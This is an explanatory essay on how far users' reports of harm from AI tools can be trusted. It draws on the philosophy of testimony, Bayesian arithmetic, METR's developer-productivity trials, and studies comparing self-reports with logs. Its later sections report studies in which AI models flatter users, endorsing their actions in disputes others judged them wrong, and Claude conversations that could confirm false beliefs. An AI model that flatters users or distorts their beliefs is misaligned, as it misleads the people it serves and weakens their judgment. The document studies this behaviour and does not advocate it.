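# User Reports of Harm from AI Tools: How Reliable They Are and Why Listeners Discount Them

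## What a user's report of harm claims, and what makes it credible

People who use AI tools such as chatbots and coding agents (programs that write and run software on a user's instructions) sometimes report that the tools have harmed their attention, work, judgment or mental health. These reports appear in blog posts, forum threads, surveys, interviews and formal complaints. Each is a self-report, a person's own account of their use, experience or state. When a listener takes it as a reason to believe something, it is also testimony, the philosophers' word for what one person tells others. How much belief it deserves depends on exactly what the person claims, and people often make several claims in a single post, some much more credible than others.

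### A post and its reply

In May 2026 a software developer named David Wilson published *The solution might be cancelling my AI subscription*. He lists 16 things he had built with AI, and guesses that he had already deleted another 50. They include a speech recognition system, a copy of the Windows 95 Notepad, a program that counts traffic in footage from street cameras, and a regional news site that he "never meant to build". He considers almost none of it useful, apart from one piece of software sold as an online service. He would usually start by asking for a quick script, and an hour later he would have something else, with the original problem still unsolved. He writes that the technology is "horrific for attention" and a "thermonuclear ADHD amplifier", and says he has seen the same effect in all his adult friends. He also calls it "genuinely amazing" when honed. He had moved to a lower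 subscription tier, hoping a quota would restrain him, then switched from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's Codex, and his use began to creep up again.

Some readers recognised themselves in the post. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it "very relatable" in a blog entry also titled *The solution might be cancelling my AI subscription*. He wrote that coding agents now take him from a vague idea to a tested and documented program in less than an hour, and that he can sensibly look after only so many such programs.

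Another reader, a blogger who writes as Numeric Citizen, reported the opposite experience on 1 June in *The Solution Was to Double Down on my AI Subscription*. In six months with Claude, the blogger had built a bookmark manager, a news-feed reader and a task manager that work together and suit the blogger's own habits. Numeric Citizen did not know the programming languages involved, has no plan to sell or release the apps, and intends to keep paying for the subscription. The blogger described the contrast with Wilson as "two different stories, two different outcomes," and acknowledged possibly having missed something in Wilson's experience.

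Listeners who reject a complaint like Wilson's tend to say either that a user who finds the tool harmful can stop paying for it, or that a critic who still uses AI is a hypocrite. A commenter gave the first reply in unpossum's forum thread *the solution might be cancelling my AI subscription*, writing that "if AI creates negative effects you shouldn't use it". Both replies assume that the complaint must be accepted or dismissed as a whole.

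### Four claims in one report

A reader can accept nearly everything in both posts, even though they seem to contradict each other, because Wilson and Numeric Citizen each describe their own experience. The posts conflict only if one of them is speaking for users in general. To see where they conflict, it helps to separate four claims that a report of harm may contain: what the person experienced, how they used the tool, that the tool caused the result, and that it affects other people too.

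A speaker is more credible on some of these claims than on others. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994) explains why by dividing a speaker's trustworthiness on a given occasion into sincerity and competence. A speaker is sincere if she believes what she says, and competent if she is in a position where her claim would be true if she made it sincerely. When there are no warning signs, Fricker lets a listener presume competence only about everyday perceptions of familiar things, very recent events in the speaker's own life, and basic facts such as where she works and what she likes. On topics that people often get wrong, the listener cannot presume competence and needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

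The claim about experience falls within the presumed range or close to it. Wilson reports a lost hour, scattered attention, and a tightness in the stomach when someone at a job interview described a team as "quite light" on AI because each member managed only up to five "rooms" of agents. Nobody is better placed than he is to know these things. But the words a speaker picks can add claims that go beyond the experience. "ADHD amplifier" implies a diagnosis, and a commenter in unpossum's thread objected that ADHD is a serious developmental disorder, not a synonym for being hooked on a phone. "Wasted" expresses a value judgment. Wilson admits that he uses many of the tools he built, but says he did not need them. Numeric Citizen also built private tools with no market and counts them as a gain. They therefore disagree partly about what is worth having, and a full record of both people's working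 hours would not settle that.

The claim about use is harder for a speaker to get right. Wilson was present at every session, but to describe months of them he has to remember and add up many forgettable evenings. In his own list, he is not sure whether he wrote his copy of Claude's interface in Python or in Rust, he has forgotten which toolkit he used for a document viewer, and he gives the number of deleted projects as "maybe 50". Fricker's presumption covers recent memories only when they are "not too finely specified". A user can say with some authority that they spent yesterday evening on a side project, but can report their average weekly hours over half a year less reliably. Log data, the records of use that software makes automatically, are often a better source for that average.

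The speaker loses most of the advantage with the causal claim, because saying that the tool caused the trouble means saying what would have happened to the same person without it. Nobody, including Wilson, observed that. Without Claude, he might have finished one good program, abandoned a dozen more slowly by hand, or lost the same evenings to something else. He does have some evidence, since he can compare himself with his earlier self and he noticed the effect within a few months of starting with Claude. But the changes that followed overlapped: a lower quota, a spell of bad service, and a new product with a faster and more pleasant interface. He cannot tell which of them affected how much he used the tools, and use is only a proxy for attention. He also offers a mechanism, that vendors design for more use, and says that ChatGPT ends even yes-or-no answers with a further question. Anyone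 can check whether it does, but finding out whether this scattered Wilson's attention would again require knowing what would have happened without it.

One of his experiments comes nearer to a test, because he deliberately changed how he wrote and looked at the result. He connected speech recognition to a program that turned his voice notes into blog posts, expecting it to encourage him to record his thoughts, and got what he calls "unbridled garbage". He blames the lack of effort, which he says left him without commitment and therefore without focus. But he could compare these posts only with his own estimate of what he would have written by hand.

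Reports of benefit have the same limitation. Willison quotes three comments by users with ADHD from a discussion of the post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One is finishing side projects for the first time because the projects now work before the user gets bored. Another used to listen to intense dance music while working and now sits in silence and talks to AI agents. The third can hardly remember feeling more engaged. These are credible accounts of how three people feel about their work, but they are no better than Wilson's as evidence of what the tool did to them.

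Speakers are worst placed to judge the claim about others, yet Wilson states that claim most flatly. He sees his friends from outside. At least once a month, one of them sends him a screenshot of an impressive new tool that he doubts will ever find a market. A friend who used AI to finish one dull job and then went for a walk would not have sent a screenshot. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people we hear from differ from those we don't. It affects which friends write to Wilson, which friends he chose in the first place, and who comments on Hacker News, since people there had to feel strongly enough to comment.

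### Trust by default, or only with grounds

Philosophers disagree about what a listener needs before believing a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main opposing positions and a group of hybrid views. One of the opposing positions, based on a principle called Presumptive Right, holds that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says unless the hearer has an undefeated "defeater", an unanswered reason to think the testimony is false or unlikely to be true. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held an early form of this view. He thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, with some sense of when not to believe it, so testimony is as basic a source of belief as eyesight. C. A. J. Coady, a modern defender, argued that a listener who tried to confirm that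 people generally speak the truth would have to verify an impossible number of facts in person or else rely on other people's word, which is what the listener was trying to check.

The rival position, Positive Reasons, also requires the hearer to have grounds for thinking the testimony reliable, and those grounds must not ultimately rest on testimony. The position goes back to David Hume, who argued in *Of Miracles*, a chapter of his 1748 *Enquiry*, that all trust in witnesses comes from past experience that reports of a given kind have usually matched the facts. Fricker calls the blanket right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She defends a local version of Positive Reasons, in which the hearer must show only that this speaker is to be trusted about this matter now, not that testimony in general is reliable.

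A stranger's blog post is close to the standard example in the dispute over default trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who ask whether a reader may believe a random blogger just because the reader has no reason to doubt the post. Their opponents reply with the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar country who asks a passer-by the way to the hotel. The traveller knows almost nothing about the passer-by but still seems entitled to believe the answer. Under default trust, a reader would accept all of Wilson's post, including what it says about friends, until something counted against it. A reader who followed Hume would first want to know how often posts of this kind have proved true.

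In practice the two readers differ less than this suggests. Fricker's reader must still watch for warning signs, but may presume that Wilson is sincere and right about his own recent experience, so both readers accept what he says about that experience. Both should hesitate over his causal claim, because Fricker grants no presumption on matters that people often get wrong, and a default truster who knows how easily people misjudge the causes of their own troubles already has a defeater. Other users' reports of benefits are a further defeater only if the reader took Wilson to be describing users in general.

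Hume and Reid also give practical, overlapping advice on judging testimony. Hume is suspicious when witnesses contradict each other, are few or of doubtful character, have an interest in what they affirm, or speak either with hesitation or with "too violent asseverations". Reid (1785), in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, asks whether the speaker had a motive to falsify, and whether the details fit together and agree with what is already known, since a detailed lie is hard to keep consistent. Wilson does well by Reid's standard, because he has no obvious reason to run down a technology he admires and his list is specific enough that a liar would struggle to keep it consistent. He does less well by Hume's, because he is only one witness and "thermonuclear" is fairly violent language.

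The main worry, however, is that the user is honestly mistaken. Hume asked whether a witness might "either deceive or be deceived", and most of these tests concern the first possibility. Wilson's many consistent details make it unlikely that he invented his projects, but they give almost no indication of whether he has mistaken the cause of his distraction.

The same limit applies to a recent defence of plain trust. In *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Herbert (2025) argues against Fricker that if reliability is what matters, a hearer gains nothing essential by monitoring speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. On Herbert's account, social norms keep most speakers honest, so a hearer who accepts what people say will mostly acquire true beliefs, and blind trust would work as well as monitoring wherever monitoring works. This is a good reason not to spend much effort hunting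 for frauds among people who complain about AI, but a poor reason to accept their causal claims, because honest people can be mostly wrong about causes and those who post about a harm are a small and unusual fraction of all users.

### How far one post should move a listener

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

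Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so odds of 1 to 5 mean the claim has a one in six chance of being true. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

Suppose a tool has a million users and harms 1,000 of them. A tenth of those 1,000 post about it, which gives 100 true posts. If 0.05% of the other 999,000 users run into similar trouble for unrelated reasons and post that the tool caused it, they add about 500 mistaken posts. A reader who knows nothing else about one of these 600 posts should give it a one in six chance of being true, even though everyone who posted was honest.

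The formula gives the same result. Before anyone posts, the odds that a given user is among the harmed are 1 to 999. A harmed user posts with a probability of 10% and any other user with a probability of 0.05%, so the likelihood ratio of a post is 200. Multiplying the initial odds by this ratio gives 200 to 999, or about 1 to 5. The post is strong evidence because it raises the chance that its writer was harmed from one in a thousand to one in six, but it is still more likely to be mistaken than true because the harm is so rare. Hume made the same point without numbers when he wrote that testimony loses force in proportion to how unusual the reported fact is.

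Now suppose some posters attach a supporting transcript of their exchange with the tool, and such transcripts are 20 times more common among true posts than among mistaken ones. For a post with a transcript, the odds of being true rise from 1:5 to 20:5, or 4:1, so it is about 80% likely to be true. For example, if 40% of 100 true posts and 2% of 500 mistaken ones include a transcript, then 40 of the 50 posts with transcripts are true. A missing transcript makes a post slightly less likely to be true. Of the remaining 550 posts, 60 are true, or about 11%.

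The result depends on the factor of 20, and not every attachment justifies one that large. Wilson's list of projects strongly supports his claim about use, because a person who had hardly touched AI could not easily produce it. The list is weak evidence for his causal claim. A developer whose attention would have wandered anyway would have built much the same half-wanted programs once he had Claude, so the factor is not far above 1. A dated record of what Wilson started, finished and dropped in the years before he subscribed would be stronger evidence, because it would help show what he would have done without Claude.

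Ten posts do not automatically carry ten times the weight of one, because likelihood ratios multiply only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Reid thought that the agreement of many witnesses could amount to demonstration, but only if they had no chance to agree on a story beforehand. Willison, Numeric Citizen and the commenters on Hacker News all wrote after reading Wilson. Even without collusion, a reader who recognises himself in a vivid post may describe his own case in its terms, and his agreement then adds less than that of someone who had never seen the post.

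What the posts cannot give, however many there are, is a rate of harm. Their number is a sum:

posts = (harmed users × share who post) + (other users × share who post by mistake)

Even when the total number of users is public, three quantities on the right-hand side remain unknown, and very different combinations of them can produce the same 600 posts. The following examples all assume a million users.

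| Users the tool harms | Share of them who post | Share of other users who post by mistake | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to count | 0.06% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.05% | about 600 |
| 6,000 | 10% | 0% | 600 |
| 60,000 | 1% | 0% | 600 |

The rate of harm in these rows ranges from zero to 6% of users. A rising count is hardly more informative. If the tool in the worked example began to harm 2,000 people instead of 1,000, the total would rise only from 600 to about 700. If instead a widely shared complaint made unharmed users twice as likely to post blaming the tool, the total would rise to about 1,100 with no additional harm. To turn a count of posts into a rate of harm, someone has to learn the posting rates of harmed and unharmed users another way, for instance by finding out what happened to a random sample of users, most of whom have never posted.

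## Experiments that compare what users say with what is measured

Nobody knows how David Wilson would have spent his evenings without Claude. For a group of people, though, an experimenter can estimate a tool's effect by deciding at random when they may use it and measuring the difference, and can then ask them what difference they think it made. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, ran such a trial with software developers in early 2025. The trial measured speed, not harm, but METR knows of no other study of AI and productivity that both measured an effect and asked the same people to estimate it.

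### Developers who felt faster and were slower

The 16 participants were experienced open-source developers. They listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. No developer did the same task both ways, so the effect of AI on any single task is unknown. But because the assignment was random, the average time for tasks done without AI was a fair estimate of how long the other tasks would have taken, on average, without it.

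Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's later summary (2026). After finishing the tasks, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the developers thought AI had cut it to about 80.

As a measurement of AI tools, this result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The trial was also small, and the true slowdown may have been as little as 2%. The developers' mistake is better established than the slowdown, because even at 2% their belief would have been wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

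METR relied on working times that the developers recorded themselves, and those times contradicted the developers' own belief. They could time a job they had just finished, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which they had never observed.

### Why the second trial could not settle the question

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

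| Trial and group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. Becker and colleagues call the new data an unreliable signal and think the true gain was probably larger, mainly because some people and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers stayed away because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they left out some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

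Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI would save half an hour on each of the first eight and eight hours on each of the other two, for a total of 20 hours in 100, or 20%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial will show a saving of 5%. METR thinks that this kind of selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that minority probably includes the heaviest users of AI.

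Some measurements were also doubtful. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others who used coding agents found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. Timing was the part of self-report that had been reliable in the first trial, but a developer running several agents may no longer be able to give a simple answer about how long a task took.

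The developers' predictions may still have contained useful information. TFD reanalysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found that AI saved 6% of the time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before the random assignment, that AI would save them at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, since TFD chose the threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and gave no margin of error. But it fits the idea that users can be roughly right about where a tool helps most while being wrong about how much it helps. The same might be true of harm. A user who says that AI distracts them more when starting projects than when fixing bugs could be right about the order but wrong about the size of the effect.

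### What workers estimate when nobody times them

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI had made their work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on which of three questions people answered.

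Speed and value come apart when AI changes what people choose to do. METR gives the example of someone who builds a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If they spend 10% of the working week on it and the rest on ordinary work that AI does not speed up, their measured speed is:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 times

A week's output would have taken 3.9 weeks by hand, but the website may have been worth very little. Wilson could truthfully report that his 16 programs showed an enormous gain in speed and almost no gain in value. A colleague who answered "three times faster" might be in the same position without having noticed.

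The wording of the questions also affected the answers. METR intended two of its value questions to be nearly equivalent, but people's answers to them differed noticeably. One was about how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other was about a fraction of the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may lean towards people with strong or unusual views about AI.

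METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains, or at least that no gain that large was visible from outside. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's sense of what agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this person was producing more work, not necessarily better work. The last two had given too little information to judge. These were the most extreme answers in the survey, so they are a poor guide to whether the typical answer was too high.

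METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected their estimates, but they may also have corrected too far, or have jobs in which AI helps less. If knowing about the trial did change their answers, then people's reports about AI depend partly on what they have read about it. The same may be true of readers who recognise themselves in a post like Wilson's.

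The respondents also estimated in retrospect that their gain in March 2025 was about 1.3 times. That month fell in the middle of METR's first trial, whose participants were slower with AI. METR points out that the figure is close to what those participants believed they had gained. The survey respondents may have been right, since the two groups did different work and value is not the same as speed. But the similarity of the two estimates is not evidence that they were, because the trial showed that its participants' estimate was wrong.

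### Twelve times faster at a desk, twice as fast as a company

AI companies also ask their own staff how much faster AI makes them. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

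From August to October 2026, METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Yet *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

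The staff may not have been wrong by a factor of six, because the two figures describe different things. An engineer may prepare an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for a training run. Suppose a research cycle takes five days of preparation and five days of waiting. If AI makes the preparation 12 times faster, the cycle falls from ten days to about 5.4, so the company would move a little under twice as fast and both figures would be correct. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

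Counting output is also inconclusive. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, argues that this cannot mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa's economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

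Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, though METR had unusual access and no obvious reason to flatter the company.

It would probably have been wrong to dismiss the employees' claims altogether because of the 2025 trial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought METR's result should have surprised nobody, because it was consistent with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. Their staff had a personal and commercial interest in the claim, but they seem to have been right that AI was speeding up the work, although "12 times" should not be treated as a measurement.

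### How people describe their own use

Users can also be wrong about what they do with AI, which is a simpler question than what it does for them. In September 2026, *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues) compared the accounts of 52 American users of ChatGPT or Claude with their chat histories. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind such chatbots.) The study focused on personal questions without a factual answer and divided them into eight roles that a chatbot can play. In four of these, called oracle roles, the user asks for a verdict, a decision or finished wording. In the other four, the user asks for help working out an answer. For example, asking whether a manager's criticism was unfair is oracle use, but asking what to consider when judging its fairness is not.

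The 52 participants first ranked the eight roles by how often they used each one. They then uploaded their histories to a tool that used Google's Gemini model to sort their 140,834 messages by role, with the earliest dating from December 2022. Only 12 participants had correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing.

Participants tended to understate how much they used the chatbot in oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most common uses, that person had left it out or ranked it in the bottom three 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. As a group, participants ranked asking the chatbot to decide third, but it was the most common use. They ranked asking it to lay out the considerations second, but it was second to last in actual use.

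Some of the discrepancy may come from the method. Gemini chose the same category as two human experts in 72% and 74% of the messages they checked, so it will have misclassified some. Participants may also have understood the roles differently. The researchers avoided mentioning possible harms, but they described the two kinds of use with phrases such as "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and most people would rather be the second kind of user. Fading memory is a less likely explanation, because the survey asked about the previous six months and the 49% and 19% did not change when Cheng and colleagues counted only messages from that period.

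After seeing the results, 92% of participants agreed that the report reflected their use accurately, and 35 of 52 expressed surprise. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. Their agreement is weaker evidence of the report's accuracy than it seems, because most of them had just misjudged the same facts and were now accepting an AI's account of them, though the tool had also shown them examples from their own messages. Nineteen said they intended to use chatbots less as oracles, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

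The participants were not typical users, because the researchers had selected people who regularly took personal matters to a chatbot, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified completed the study. The researchers also did not measure whether oracle use hurt anyone. Still, their findings give listeners reason to be careful with a statement such as "I only use it to think things through", even from a contented user.

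### How errors about use distort a link with wellbeing

Researchers found similar problems with older media. In a 2021 meta-analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry and colleagues found that self-reported and logged use correlated only moderately and that people's estimates were rarely accurate, with errors in both directions. Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, mention another study in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated how often they visited it.

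Such errors matter for harm because many studies ask people how much they use a technology and how they feel, and then look for a link. If reported use is actual use plus an error, then:

covariance(reported use, wellbeing) = covariance(actual use, wellbeing) + covariance(error, wellbeing)

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. When the errors are random, and so unrelated to either use or wellbeing, the last term is zero. But random errors still scatter the reports, which weakens the correlation, a version of covariance scaled to run from −1 to 1:

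observed correlation = true correlation × correlation between reported and actual use

If the true correlation between use and wellbeing is −0.30, and reported use correlates with actual use at 0.4, a survey of reported use will show a correlation of about −0.12. In a sample of 100 people, that is hard to distinguish from zero, so the researcher may conclude that heavy use is harmless.

Errors that depend on how people feel can do more damage, because they can create a false link between heavy use and unhappiness or hide a real one. Suppose everyone uses a chatbot for ten hours a week, but unhappy users dwell on it and report 14 hours while happy users report nine. The survey will show that unhappy people use the chatbot more, although everyone uses it equally. Now suppose unhappy users spend 14 hours and happy users ten, but the unhappy users are embarrassed and report ten. The survey will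 show no difference between the groups. A larger sample would not help in either case, because it would make the estimate more precise without removing the error.

One participant in the data-donation study "felt a little gross" on learning how often they had asked the AI what to do. But Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the unhappiest participants misreported the most, so their results don't show whether surveys of chatbot use overstate or understate a link with wellbeing.

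Log data would remove most of these errors about use, but researchers could not tell from the logs what caused what. Another participant said they tended to ask AI to make their decisions when they were under stress, and went back to working things out for themselves when life returned to normal. That person's logs would show heavy oracle use in the worst months, just as they would if the chatbot had caused the stress.

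### Distress, and the limits of the comparison with speed

Some harms can't be checked against a log. A chatbot's records can show that someone opened it 40 times in a day, but the record might look the same for an enthusiast with a deadline and a person who has been trying all day to stop. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about TikTok, the short-video app. They note that addiction depends on the harm a compulsion does, not on the amount of use. They gave 1,590 users a six-question addiction scale, asked them directly whether they considered themselves addicted, and classed 27% as highly likely to be addicted.

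They then tried to identify the highly likely addicted users from the viewing records of 107 participants. These users watched more and returned more often, but a program trained on the records identified them only moderately well, with an F1 score of at least 0.55. F1 combines the share of addicted users that a program finds with the share of the users it flags who are addicted. If both shares were 55%, the score would be 0.55. The survey answers determined who counted as addicted in this test.

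People can still be wrong about their own distress. Of the users who reached the usual threshold on the scale, only 55% agreed that they were addicted to TikTok. The others may have been unwilling to use the word, or the scale may classify too many people as addicted. Researchers can compare such answers with one another, or with what friends and doctors notice, but they have no record of the correct answer to check them against.

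The developers' mistake about speed is a reason to doubt the causal part of a report of harm, but not what the person says they felt. A claim such as "It has ruined my concentration" is in one respect harder to get right than an estimate of speed, because a developer at least knows when a task starts and finishes, while people have no similar way to measure their concentration.

People who report harm may not err in the same direction as the people in these studies. In the 2025 trial, people gave AI too much credit, and in the data-donation study they under-reported a kind of use that many of them then wanted to cut down. If errors about harm followed the same pattern, users would complain too little. But METR's volunteers had not come to complain, and someone who is already angry with a tool might just as readily blame it for a bad month it didn't cause. A listener who uses the trial to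 dismiss Wilson's causal claim should be just as doubtful of Numeric Citizen's, since the developers in the trial falsely believed that AI had helped them.

A direct test would look much like METR's first trial. Researchers would randomly choose the weeks when people could use AI, measure an outcome such as the share of projects they finish, and then ask them how much the tool had helped or hurt. None of the studies above did this for attention or distress. Wilson could try a rough version by tossing a coin at the start of each month to decide whether to use Claude, writing down what he started and finished, and guessing the difference between months with and without Claude before he looked at the list.

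## Harm that users do not notice

David Wilson has a reason to toss that coin because he already suspects that something is wrong. Numeric Citizen is happy with the apps, so he has no such suspicion and has made no complaint that anyone could investigate. Listeners often take this contentment as evidence that a tool does no harm. It is good evidence against some harms, such as misery, which people can hardly feel without knowing it. But people can feel fine after taking bad advice or failing to learn something.

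### Advice that flatters

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user instead of being accurate or giving good advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this and how it affects people. They sent 11,587 queries to 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. Of these, 2,000 came from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask other users who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which other users had blamed the writer, yet the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. These models are now old, and Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across model generations but has not disappeared.

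Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, with 804 and 801 participants, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum. Each person read one reply that either endorsed what they had done or matched the forum's verdict against them. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that was either flattering or critical. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

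| Experiment | Feeling in the right, flattering compared with critical | Willingness to repair, flattering compared with critical |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined disputes, 804 people | 2.04 points higher | 1.45 points lower |
| Imagined disputes, 801 people | 1.53 points higher | 1.03 points lower |
| Real conflicts, 800 people | 1.04 points higher | 0.49 points lower |

Most of these outcomes are stated intentions, which people do not always act on. Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute, which are a little closer to behaviour. Among those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in these messages, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

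Participants who received flattering replies rated them 9% to 15% higher in quality than others rated the critical ones. They also trusted the source more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody was choosing between them. The advice had also helped shape how participants saw the dispute before they judged its quality, and those who became more convinced they were right would naturally think well of an adviser who agreed with them.

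Scepticism about AI did not protect people from its flattery. In the experiment with 801 participants, the researchers told some people that a reply came from a person and others that the same text came from an AI. People trusted the supposed AI less and thought its reply was worse, but the researchers found no significant difference in how far the flattery shifted the two groups' judgments. A user who says "I take what it tells me with a pinch of salt" may be sincere and still be influenced by it.

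The experiments leave it unclear whether flattery harmed people. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people often read neutral replies as approval. The difference could therefore arise because flattery hardened people's positions, criticism softened them, or both. It is also unknown how the participants would have felt if they had talked to no one. The third experiment used real conflicts, and nobody had established who was right in them. Some participants had probably behaved well, and it would have been reasonable for them to be reluctant to apologise. The experiments with imagined disputes are stronger on this point because Reddit users had already judged who was right, though other people might have judged differently.

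### What users thought of risky conversations with Claude

Cheng and colleagues arranged the flattery themselves, while Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026, *Who's in Charge?*) looked for similar exchanges in ordinary use of Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team calls a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

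A transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they did next, so the researchers classified conversations by "disempowerment potential", meaning whether an exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They compare this with seeing a doctor. The doctor knows more than the patient and controls the prescription, so every appointment has some potential to disempower the patient. Whether it does depends on how well the doctor serves the patient's interests as the patient sees them.

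The study covered about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales. On the scale for beliefs, a conversation was mild if Claude left a small factual error uncorrected, moderate if it endorsed a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. On the scale for value judgments, a conversation was severe if the user trusted only Claude's ethical guidance. On the scale for actions, it was severe if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of their life.

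| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% in software development. Severe potential was rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

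These rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise. When they compared Opus's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a program that called everything mild would be within one level on all but the severe cases. Small errors also matter more when severe cases are so rare. If Opus wrongly marked 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe on the scale for beliefs, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 1 in 1,300 rate.

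The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average on all three scales. This doesn't mean that users prefer to lose their independence, because people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply to the same question.

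When a transcript contained signs of an actual effect, the ratings depended on the kind of effect. Users who seemed to have acted or judged against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave fewer thumbs up than average, while users who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave more. Part of this difference comes from how the effects were identified. Regret was one of the main signs that a user had acted against their values, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to praise the conversation. The signs of a false belief included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which tend to come from delighted users. Even so, a person who has come to believe something false will not usually rate the conversation down for it, because the belief seems true to them.

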